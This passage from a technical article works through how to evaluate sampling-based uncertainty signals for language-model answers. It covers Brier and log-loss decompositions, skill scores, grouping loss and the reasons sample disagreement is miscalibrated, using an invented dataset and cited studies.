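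This version is also more practical for scores that take many values. If such scores are binned and the bin averages are put into Murphy's formula, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the averaging has changed the scores. Terms computed as differences between Brier scores always add up. This version also makes the choice of recalibration method visible, and that choice can matter a lot. Siegert's example uses 27 summers, with 24 weather simulations for each. The forecast probability that a summer will be warmer than the last is the share of simulations in which it is. The Brier score was 0.139. Recalibration with five bins lowered it to 0.116, which implies a miscalibration term of about 0.022. A fitted logistic curve lowered it only to 0.128, which implies a term of 0.010.

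The five-bin figure is probably too high, since some of those bins held only four summers and their rates must partly reflect luck. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a decomposition computed on a finite sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. In the invented data, a score that stated the true risk in each of the four groups would still have an average miscalibration term of 0.0008 on 1,000 answers, purely by chance. That is small compared with 0.0115, but on 100 answers the average would be 0.008.

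### Beating the base rate

The decomposition gives "informative yet miscalibrated" an exact meaning. A signal is informative if its resolution is above 0, and miscalibrated if its miscalibration term is above 0. Nothing prevents both. Subtracting the Brier score of the constant 0.26 leaves

Brier(d) − Brier(base rate) = miscalibration − resolution,

so an uncorrected signal beats the base rate only while its resolution exceeds its miscalibration term. For d the margin is 0.0319 − 0.0115 = 0.0204.

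Forecasters usually divide that margin by the score of the base rate and call the result a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier(d) / Brier(base rate) = 0.0204 / 0.1924 = 0.106.

Perfect recalibration would raise it to 0.166. Reading d directly as a probability loses a bit more than a third of that achievable value. Brier made the same comparison in 1950. In today's units, ten rain forecasts scored 0.095, and a constant forecast of 30 percent, the share of rainy cases, would have scored 0.21. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

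Two scores from earlier sections fail the test. Cubing the error rates leaves the resolution at 0.0319 but gives a miscalibration term of 0.0603 and a Brier score of 0.2208. A user would do better to assume a 26 percent risk every time. The conversion 1 − e^(−entropy) also narrowly fails, with a miscalibration term of 0.0323 and a Brier score of 0.1928. Dividing the same entropies by log 10 gives a Brier score of 0.1785, which beats the base rate, so whether the signal passes here depends only on the conversion.

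The Brier score also distinguishes between calibrated scores that ECE does not. The constant 0.26, the version that merges the rows for 0.2 and 0.4, and the full set of row error rates all have a miscalibration term of 0. Their Brier scores are 0.1924, 0.163 and 0.1605, which differ only because of resolution.

A margin over the base rate needs an error bar. Serafini and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the difference between two scores and expressing no preference if it includes 0. For d against the constant 0.26, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0067, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.007 to 0.034. With only 100 answers in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.06, too wide to show whether raw d was better than the base rate. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 cases and true risks spread evenly between 0 and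 0.2, even forecasts equal to the true risks scored worse than the observed base rate 6 percent of the time.

The base rate may also be too easy a reference to beat. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever a user would rely on without the forecast. For temperature forecasts in a warming climate, a prediction based on the previous year was a better reference than the long-run average, and switching to it cut the measured resolution (on a related score for continuous quantities) from 0.079 to 0.043. The equivalent for a question-answering system might be a known error rate for each subject. If a user already knows that the system is weak on chemistry, the evaluation should not credit a signal for being higher on chemistry questions.

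### The same split for log-loss

Log-loss splits in the same way. Within a group, its average is

H(e_k) + KL(e_k ‖ r_k), where KL(e ‖ r) = e log(e/r) + (1 − e) log((1 − e)/(1 − r)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the stated risk equals the error rate and positive otherwise. It plays the part of the squared gap. The average of H(e_k) over the groups is H(E | U), the entropy of the error given the signal, and it measures how uncertain a user still is about an answer after seeing the signal. So

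log-loss = Σ w_k KL(e_k ‖ r_k) + H(E | U).

If H(ē) is the entropy at the base rate, the difference H(ē) − H(E | U) is the mutual information between the error and the signal, I(E; U). It takes the place of resolution:

log-loss = Σ w_k KL(e_k ‖ r_k) − I(E; U) + H(ē).

Computing I(E; U) requires a record of which answers were wrong, unlike computing the mutual information that measures ensemble disagreement. Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into terms for calibration and resolution.

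On the invented data, H(ē) is 0.573 nats and H(E | U) is 0.490 nats. The mutual information is therefore 0.083 nats, or 0.12 bits, and no way of turning d into a risk can lower the log-loss on these answers below H(ē) by more than that. Squaring d or taking its entropy would not change the mutual information, as long as the four groups stay distinct.

Raw d, however, has an infinite log-loss, because −log 0 is infinite and 50 of the answers with a stated risk of 0 are wrong. A single such answer makes the log-loss infinite, so log-loss can't be used to compare sampling signals that each give a risk of 0 to at least one wrong answer.

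The remedy is to keep the stated risk away from 0 and 1. One old method adds two imaginary samples to the ten real ones, one that agrees with the answer and one that differs. The stated risk becomes (10d + 1)/12, which takes the values 0.083, 0.25, 0.417 and 0.75. The method uses no labels, so the score is still unfitted.

| Stated risk | Brier | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26 for every answer | 0.1924 | 0.573 |
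| d | 0.1720 | infinite |
| d, with 0 replaced by 0.01 | 0.1711 | 0.579 |
| (10d + 1)/12 | 0.1636 | 0.498 |
| Error rate of the row | 0.1605 | 0.490 |

The smoothed version comes within 0.008 nats of perfect recalibration, partly by luck. With ten samples, the recipe turns 0 into 1/12, or 0.083, which is close to the actual error rate of 0.10. If the same four values of d had come from 100 samples, the signal would sort the answers exactly as before, but the recipe would be (100d + 1)/102. It would turn 0 into 0.0098, and the log-loss would rise to 0.578, slightly worse than always predicting the base rate.

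The small number that replaces 0 is as arbitrary here as it was for CSR. Changing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the log-loss from 0.579 to 0.690, and the signal has a lower log-loss than the base rate only if the number is above about 0.011. A paper that reports log-loss for a signal that is often 0 should therefore state its smoothing rule.

### When the two scores disagree

In the third row of the table, d does better than the base rate on the Brier score but worse on log-loss. Both scores are strictly proper, so the true risk is the best forecast under either one. But Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scores can rank competing forecasts differently when none of them is perfect.

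The slopes in the propriety proofs explain the difference. The expected Brier penalty has slope 2(r − q), and the expected log-loss has slope (r − q)/(r(1 − r)). The log-loss slope is larger by a factor of 1/(2r(1 − r)), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and about 50 at r = 0.01, so log-loss gives far more weight than the Brier score to errors near 0 and 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the choice between the two as a value judgment about where precision matters, with log-loss suited to cases such as extreme weather, where small probabilities have large consequences.

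Suppose the true risk is 0.1, and one score gives 0.01 and another gives 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are 0.098 and 0.113, so the Brier score favours 0.01 because it is closer to the true risk. Their expected log-losses are 0.470 and 0.398, so log-loss favours 0.25. Hoessly discusses a more extreme version with 0 in place of 0.01. The Brier score still favours 0, although most people would rather be told 25 percent.

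Log-loss can also penalise errors of equal size differently. If the true risk is 0.1, stating either 0.05 or 0.15 adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, but stating 0.05 adds 0.021 to the expected log-loss and stating 0.15 adds only 0.011. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) gives the general rule that log-loss favours errors towards more uncertainty, while the Brier score treats both directions equally. Log-loss is therefore the harsher test for an uncertainty signal whose main fault is that it falls to 0 too readily.

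Bad calibration isn't required for a disagreement. Here are two signals that could come from the same 1,000 answers, both perfectly calibrated:

| | Groups | Brier | Log-loss | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal A | 200 answers with no errors, 800 with 32.5 percent wrong | 0.1755 | 0.504 | 0.635 |
| Signal B | 850 answers with 20 percent wrong, 150 with 60 percent wrong | 0.1720 | 0.526 | 0.633 |

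Signal B has the better Brier score and signal A the better log-loss, while their AUROCs are nearly equal. Signal A identifies 200 answers that need no checking, and log-loss strongly rewards justified certainty. Signal B identifies a group in which most answers are wrong. The choice between them depends on whether the user wants to know which answers to trust or which to check, so general arguments about scoring rules cannot settle it.

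Recalibration can raise log-loss substantially while barely changing the Brier score, so checking only the Brier score can hide the damage. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) trained classifiers on German credit data, fitted a recalibration map on separate cases and scored the results on a third set. For a random forest, the Brier score stayed at 0.17, while log-loss rose from 0.52 to 0.63. For the average of two models, the Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.18 and log-loss from 0.52 to 0.75. They attribute the damage to distortions such as steps in the fitted map. Some steps were probably close to 0 or 1, where a few wrong predictions raise log-loss a lot but the Brier score very little.

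Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation. One reason given is that it is the only strictly proper score that is "local", meaning it depends only on the probability assigned to what actually happened. This is not a reason to prefer it for risk scores, because with only two outcomes, the probability of a right answer fixes the probability of a wrong one, so every score is local. The other reason, that log-loss has a direct meaning in bits of information, still applies.

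Serafini and colleagues are more even-handed, suggesting log-loss where overconfidence could lead to deaths and the Brier score where it is less dangerous. They also mention the complaint that a few improbable events can dominate likelihood-based scores. Reporting both seems sensible for sampling signals, because the Brier score works on the raw signal without smoothing and log-loss shows whether the low end of the scale can be trusted.

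### Low scores when errors are rare

When few answers are wrong, even a constant risk score gets a low Brier score. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, assigning every answer a risk of 0 gives a Brier score of 0.01, and assigning every answer a risk of 0.01 gives 0.0099. The base-rate uncertainty ē(1 − ē) shrinks along with the base rate, which lowers the Brier score of every reasonable risk score.

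Hoessly's simulations show how comparing Brier scores across data sets can mislead. The true risks came from two models, one of osteoporosis, which about 7 percent of the people in the data had, and one of smoking, at about 26 percent. Predicting the true risks gave a median Brier score of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. Adding 0.1 to every osteoporosis risk more than doubled the average prediction, but the score was 0.064, still far below that of the perfect smoking predictions. Data sets with the same base rate can also differ in how their true risks are spread, and perfect predictions get a low score if most of those risks are near 0 or 1 and a high one if most are near 0.5.

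When errors are rare, the Brier score also penalizes a forecast of 0 very little. Stating r when the true risk is q adds (r − q)² to the expected penalty. Stating 0 therefore adds q², and stating anything above 2q adds more. Serafini and colleagues note, in the earthquake setting, that with a true risk of 0.001 a forecast of 0 beats every forecast above 0.002. A risk score that correctly flags such a danger but puts it at 0.003 thus does worse than one that always reports 0. Under log-loss, a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty whenever the true risk is above 0.

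The skill score partly corrects this problem. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, and a signal picks out 200 answers that include all 100 errors. After calibration, those 200 answers have a stated risk of 0.5 and the rest have a risk of 0. The Brier score is 0.005, only 0.0049 lower than the score from always predicting the base rate. Recalibrated d improved on its own base-rate score by 0.0319, more than six times as much. Yet the signal for the rare errors is obviously better, with a skill score of 0.49 against 0.166 for d. Absolute differences in Brier score are therefore of little use for comparing signals across data sets with different error rates, and even the skill score should be reported with the base rate.

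### Grouping loss

Every quantity so far treats answers with the same value of d as interchangeable, but some of them may be more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose that half of the 500 unanimous answers in the invented data are simple sums, of which 2 percent are wrong, and half are obscure facts, of which 18 percent are wrong. The sums then contribute 5 errors and the facts 45, for the same total of 50 as before.

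A stated risk of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it is five times the true rate for the sums and a little over half the true rate for the facts. These errors can't be detected from the signal or its calibration curve. The reliability diagram shows a single point exactly on the diagonal, and the miscalibration term is 0.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give this loss its own term. Let Q be the true risk given everything observable about the question, and let C be the error rate given only the signal. For a risk score R,

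Brier = E[(R − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

where E[·] denotes an average over the answers. The middle term is the grouping loss, and it is the variance of the true risk among answers that share a value of the signal. It arises because the signal compresses everything known about a question into one number. Their identity holds for every proper score. In the log-loss version, the grouping loss is the mutual information between the error and the features of the question, given the signal.

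For the unanimous answers, the true risks are 0.08 on either side of 0.10, so the variance is 0.0064. They make up half the data set, which gives a grouping loss of 0.0032 overall, if the answers in the other three rows are all alike. The Brier score of raw d now splits into

0.1720 = 0.0115 + 0.0032 + 0.1573.

Recalibration can remove the 0.0115 but not the 0.0032, because any map from d to a risk gives sums and facts with the same d the same risk. Zhu and Ebert describe the same limit in weather forecasting, where statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Using the kind of question as well as d could lower the Brier score to 0.1573 and raise the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.773. The gain in log-loss would be 0.020 nats, about a quarter of what d itself contributes, compared with only a tenth for the Brier score. The share is larger in log-loss because the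 sums and the facts separate near 0, where log-loss is most sensitive.

The grouping loss of a coarser signal relative to a finer one equals the resolution that the finer signal adds. For example, the constant 0.26 has no miscalibration, but its grouping loss relative to d is 0.0319, which is the resolution of d. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme example in which two equally common kinds of case, with true risks of 0.9 and 0.1, all receive a score of 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated, but grouping loss makes up 0.16 of its total loss of 0.25.

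They also simulated data with known true risks, which let them measure each term. Recalibration brought the miscalibration term close to 0 and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Adding a second input to the model reduced the grouping loss substantially, and rounding the score to a few values increased it. The effect of rounding matters for sampling signals because with ten samples d can take only eleven values, and half the answers in the invented data share one of them.

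Two risk scores can have the same Brier score even though recalibration would repair one and not help the other. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first score is the true risk plus 0.1, cut off at 1, and the second is the true risk with 0.1 added or subtracted at random. Both have a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for the true risks. The first score is miscalibrated, and subtracting 0.1 repairs it completely except in the cases that were cut off. The second is already calibrated, except near the ends of the scale, because the true risk is above the stated risk as often as below it. Its excess Brier score over the true risks is all grouping loss, which no recalibration map can reduce.

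The remaining 0.1573 is irreducible only given what the user can observe. If long sums failed more often than short ones, noting their length would move part of this amount into the grouping loss. Grouping loss is hard to measure outside simulations because nobody knows Q. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in for Q, which requires labelled cases and the features of each question. A simpler check is to compute the error rate separately for each recognisable kind of question at the same value of the signal. This would reveal the difference between the sums and the facts, but it can only find differences that somebody thought to look for.

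## Why a signal never fitted to errors is miscalibrated

A risk score is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its values lowers its expected penalty under a strictly proper scoring rule. A relabelling replaces each stated risk r with a number κ(r), so answers with the same score get the same new score. This theorem comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023).

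If the score is calibrated, a share r of the answers with a score of r are wrong, so a strictly proper rule gives those answers their lowest expected penalty at r. This holds for every r, so no relabelling can lower the average penalty. If the score is not calibrated, replacing each r with the actual error rate of the answers that have it lowers their expected penalty wherever the two numbers differ, which lowers the average.

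This is the relabelling that lowered the Brier score of d from 0.1720 to 0.1605. Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for scores that are only roughly calibrated. They consider relabellings that change the score gradually, and write G for the largest fall in the Brier score that any of these can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error S, which is the largest average of (E − R)·η(R) over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Then

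S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

For d, S is 0.070, so G must lie between 0.005 and 0.14. G is 0.0115, which is the whole miscalibration term, because the relabelling that corrects d is gradual enough for G to include it.

The theorem explains why fitting a score to errors tends to calibrate it. If a fitted score were 0.10 too low for every unanimous answer, adding 0.10 there would lower the loss, and training would probably make such a simple change. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a state-of-the-art neural network has few of these "easy gains" left, because a few extra layers could do the relabelling. Because d is never fitted to errors, the possible gain of 0.0115 remains. Developers train language models with log-loss, but that loss scores predictions of the next token, not of whether an answer is wrong.

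Fitting doesn't guarantee calibration either. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log-loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true value is 0.5. Mapping the predicted probabilities to different ones would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the resulting function. A decision tree can, because the mapping only changes the numbers at its leaves.

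An untrained signal is therefore calibrated only if its values happen to be right. The theorem doesn't determine which way they will be wrong. That depends on how the signal is made, and at least six features of sampling signals move their reliability curves off the diagonal.

### The scale is arbitrary

The value of a signal depends on settings that are unrelated to errors. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and its only rival has 0.4. If the system delivers the likelier token, an average of 40 percent of the samples will differ from it at temperature 1, 31 percent at 0.5, and 45 percent at 2. The delivered answer and its chance of being wrong are the same at all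 three temperatures.

Researchers sample at different temperatures. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used 1.0.

The number of possible answers also affects the scale. A model that guesses at random among four options is wrong 75 percent of the time, but the entropy of ten such guesses is at most 1.37, or 0.59 after division by log 10. If the model instead guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999, the ten guesses will usually all differ, and the divided entropy will be 1. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested models on one benchmark of each kind, the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond and the competition mathematics of AIME. Ding notes that agreement can hardly fall below one quarter on GPQA Diamond but can fall much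 further on AIME.

A change of scale that is the same for every question, like the two conversions of semantic entropy, only moves the points of the reliability diagram sideways. In a test set that mixes question formats, a change of scale that differs between formats can also change the order of the points.

### The signal has no base rate

Computing d for a question takes only the samples for that question, so the result can't reflect how often the system is wrong in general. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. In terms of odds (the share wrong divided by the share right),

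odds of error at d = base-rate odds × P(d | wrong) / P(d | right).

The signal contributes only the ratio on the right. In the invented data, the base-rate odds are 0.26/0.74 = 0.351. The samples are unanimous for 50 of the 260 wrong answers and 450 of the 740 right ones, so the ratio is 0.316. The odds of error are then 0.351 × 0.316 = 0.111, or an error rate of 0.10.

Now give the same system easier or harder questions, and assume that d is distributed as before among wrong answers and among right ones. The actual error rates become:

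| d | Base rate 0.05 | Base rate 0.26 | Base rate 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The AUROC is 0.747 in every column, but the curve moves up and down with the base rate. On the easy questions, d overstates the risk everywhere except at 0. On the hard ones, it is almost exactly right at 0.8 and far too low elsewhere.

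Ding's results on GPQA Diamond show the same effect in real models. Ding analysed 50 samples per question and looked at cases where at least 80 percent of them agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 50 percent of these cases for GPT-4.1 nano and 28 percent for GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt to reason step by step. Over all cases, the error rates were 60 and 42 percent. If high agreement had been as informative for mini as for nano, Bayes' rule would put mini's error rate at high agreement at 33 percent, so the base rate accounts for most, but not all, of the difference. The full GPT-4.1 model was wrong 52 percent of the time overall. The same calculation gives 42 percent at high agreement, but the actual figure was 48 percent, so agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer for that model than for nano.

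### The same mistake in every sample

Sampling tests only consistency, so a false belief that appears in every sample gets a risk of 0. For this reason, *Position*, a 2026 paper, describes most current uncertainty methods for language models as a kind of clustering.

Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question and picked out the errors where every sample had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied between samples. A value near or below 0.5 is largely a result of the selection, since these errors were chosen for having no spread in meaning. More worryingly, in families of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed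 about the same or rose slightly. The share of errors that sampling can't reveal therefore grows as models improve.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found much the same among answers that a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. More than 68 percent of the confident errors persisted across ten new samples, and agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the probabilities still reflected a little of the model's uncertainty when the samples no longer did.

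Reasoning makes repeated mistakes more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning from the same weights. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. On one set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. The model also makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two averages come from different problems, but the increase remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems where both modes went wrong.

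C has a considerable effect on d. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 80 percent of its samples, and the delivered answer is one of the wrong ones. Another sample matches it with probability 0.8 × C, so the expected d is 0.76 at C = 0.30 and 0.61 at C = 0.49, although the model is wrong equally often in both cases.

A model can also repeat an answer without believing it. In a test by Ding that Althoubi summarises, shuffling the answer options lowered the majority's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Vague questions can also produce agreement. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed essential context from 539 questions, and the models nearly always picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence instead of asking what the question meant. All of this raises the observed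 error rate at the left-hand end of the reliability curve, where the stated risk is close to 0.

### Too few samples

Ten samples can also miss a real disagreement. If 20 percent of all possible samples would contradict an answer, the chance that none of the ten does is 0.8^10 = 0.107, so about one such answer in nine gets a d of 0. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000. Taking more samples makes such misses rare, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that every sample repeats.

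Small samples flatten the reliability curve, and missed disagreements are half of this effect. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, demonstrated it with 200,000 synthetic weather forecasts. They made the forecasts perfectly reliable by drawing each outcome from the same distribution as the members of its forecast ensemble. The curve still became flatter as the ensemble shrank from 250 members to 11, because of regression to the mean. A very high share in a small sample often arises by chance from a more moderate true share, and the outcomes follow the true share. Likewise, a very low share often comes from a higher true share. The average forecast stays correct, so the curve tilts without moving up or down.

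Spaeth and Roberts show that the expected slope can be worked out from the ensemble alone, without any outcomes. The same reasoning works for d. Let V be the variance of the true shares of contradicting samples, and m their mean. With k samples,

Var(d) = V + (m(1 − m) − V) / k.

In the invented data, Var(d) is 0.064, m is 0.20 and k is 10, so V = 0.0533. Even if each answer's true share equaled its probability of being wrong, the curve's slope would be only 0.0533/0.064 = 0.83.

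Calculating semantic entropy from counts also gives a value that is too low on average. With two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69 and ten samples give an average of 0.64. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples give an average of only 1.77 because some of the answers usually fail to appear. The bias is largest for the most uncertain questions, which end up too far to the left on the diagram.

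McCabe and colleagues measured this bias with between 5 and 100 samples, using as the true value an entropy computed from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities. At ten samples, the usual estimate was clearly too low. The mean squared error was largest for biomedical questions, some of which had many acceptable answers. It ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 on those questions across five models. Their correction uses a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples contain k different answers, of which f appear only once, the estimated number of possible answers is kn/(n − f). For example, six matching samples and four that all differ contain 5 different answers, so the estimate is 5 × 10/6, or about 8. A variant of this correction lowered the error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83.

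Using the model's probabilities in place of counts doesn't remove the problem. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give an example in which five sampled answers have 80 percent of the total probability in one version and 40 percent in the other. Standard semantic entropy is the same for both, because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1 and so discards the probability of answers that weren't sampled. Their measure keeps that probability and gives 1.83 for the first version and 2.20 for the second.

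Better estimates can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a prior belief about how the answers are distributed and update it with each sample. With 59 percent of the samples, they matched the original method's AUROC, which measures ranking rather than calibration.

### Spread without error

Samples can also differ when none of them is wrong. If a question has N equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, the negative log-probability of any one answer is log N, and on average a fraction 1 − 1/N of the samples differ from the delivered answer. For example, a model that is asked to name a desert animal and chooses evenly among four correct ones would get a d of about 0.75, with no risk of error.

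Goloburda and colleagues tested this with related versions of the same questions, one with a single right answer and one with several. The five models were about equally accurate on both. The researchers rejected the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on the others, and all 16 signals they tested scored lower on the questions with several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper fall on ambiguous questions, to nearly random performance.

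Varied wording has a similar effect. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an illustrative medical example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. If risk is one minus the probability of the exact wording, the risk for "urgent review" rises from 0.55 to 0.80, although the two phrases still have a combined probability of 0.60. Grouping answers by meaning removes this effect, but 0.60 is still a probability of certain words. In Dixon's example, calibration on separate cases converts it into a 0.51 probability that the patient's condition is urgent.

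The grouping can also fail. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out that "queen elizabeth ii" implies "queen elizabeth" but not the reverse, so a test that requires implication in both directions counts them as different answers. Harmless spread of all these kinds lowers the right-hand part of the reliability curve, because answers with a high stated risk turn out to be right.

### A delivered answer that is better than the samples

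A sampling signal describes how the model behaves when its answers are sampled at random, but users often get an answer chosen less randomly. McCabe and colleagues computed their signals from samples at temperature 1.0, then graded a separate answer generated at 0.1, which is close to always taking the most likely token. Other systems return the most common of several answers.

Suppose a model slips in 40 percent of its attempts at a calculation, and each slip leads to a different wrong number. Then d is about 0.4, which matches the error rate of a single random sample, but the most common answer is almost always right. Even if every slip led to the same wrong number, a vote among eleven samples would lower the error rate from 40 to 25 percent.

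The usual benefit is smaller. In Althoubi's experiments, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on the main mathematics benchmark and between 9 and 16 percent on the four others. Voting can also make results worse when the most common answer is wrong. Althoubi cites a study of GPQA Diamond in which voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of questions for one model and 66 percent for another. Careful selection therefore lowers the curve only where the most common answer tends to be right.

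### The flattened curve of the invented data

The curve for d has a slope of 0.69, and its average stated risk of 0.20 is lower than the base rate of 0.26. The small number of samples can explain part of the slope. We can estimate how much it explains in each row by assuming that the true shares of contradicting samples follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If that distribution has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.0533, the expected true share at a given d is (10d + 0.4)/12.

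| d | Expected true share | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The small number of samples would explain about 17 of the 50 errors among the unanimous answers and half of the gap at 0.8. Unlimited samples would raise the slope from 0.69 to about 0.825, which is still too flat, and would not change the average stated risk.

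In the first three rows, the actual error rate is 7 to 10 percentage points above the expected true share. Repeated mistakes would have this effect, most clearly in the unanimous row, where about 33 errors would stay hidden however many more samples were drawn. Because d has no base rate, nothing in it corrects the shortfall. In the last row, the error rate is 10 points below the expected true share, which would happen if some of those questions had several right answers or the delivered answers were better than a typical sample. The arbitrary scale could contribute in every row, since a different temperature would have given different values of d. The 1,000 answers don't show how much each of these contributes. Finding out would require recording which questions have more than one right answer and marking the individual samples as well as the delivered answers.

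### Why the signal remains informative

When a model hasn't learned an answer, its samples usually vary more and are wrong more often. Goloburda and colleagues explain that, when a question has a single right answer, a model that has learned it will give it consistently, while one that hasn't will assign low probabilities and produce a variety of answers. If the most common answer makes up a share s of the samples, then a share of at least 1 − s is wrong, because at most one of the distinct answers can be right. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the samples are right, and the lower bound on errors doesn't hold when a question has several right answers.

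Agreement is still evidence, because right answers always coincide and wrong ones often don't. Suppose that a model is right in half of its samples on every question. Two right samples agree with certainty, and two wrong ones agree with probability C, so the error rate among agreeing pairs is

C / (1 + C).

Althoubi's lowest value of C, the probability that two wrong answers match, was 0.096, for the larger model without reasoning on AIME. With that value, agreement between two samples would lower the error rate from 50 to 9 percent. The highest value was 0.771, for the smaller model with reasoning on GPQA Diamond and the larger one on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test. With that value, the error rate would fall only to 44 percent. If wrong answers always matched, agreement would not lower the error rate at all.

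Most real cases lie between these extremes. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The correlation was positive in all twelve, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

This pattern does not always hold, and a signal's relationship to correctness can even reverse. In the smaller Qwen3 model that Althoubi tested, a higher average log-probability of the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on, even though the weights were identical. Anyone who assumed that the relationship stayed the same would have checked the safer answers instead of the riskier ones.

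## When an unfitted signal turns out calibrated

Sampling signals are sometimes calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that agreement between samples is often close to the true probability of a right answer when the samples come from a base model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, with no later training to follow instructions.

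The method draws 50 answers to a question, groups them by meaning and takes the most common answer as the model's answer. That answer's share of the samples is the confidence, and the risk score is 1 minus that share. This score is the variation ratio, with samples in place of ensemble members. Nobody fitted the shares to a record of errors, so their calibration needs an explanation.

### From tokens to answers

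The explanation extends the relabelling theorem, under which a score is calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected penalty. Base models are trained to minimise log-loss, a strictly proper penalty, but on tokens rather than answers. Nakkiran and colleagues connect tokens to answers in three steps, and have fully proved only the first.

**A miscalibrated share leaves a possible gain (proved).** Suppose that on questions with 70 percent agreement, the most common answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Now scale down every wording of that answer so that their total probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and scale up all other answers from 0.3 to 0.4. When the most common answer is right, the log-loss on the correct text rises by log(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 nats. When it is wrong, the log-loss falls by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 nats. The average change is

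0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023,

which is a gain of 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence in both directions: the shares are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss.

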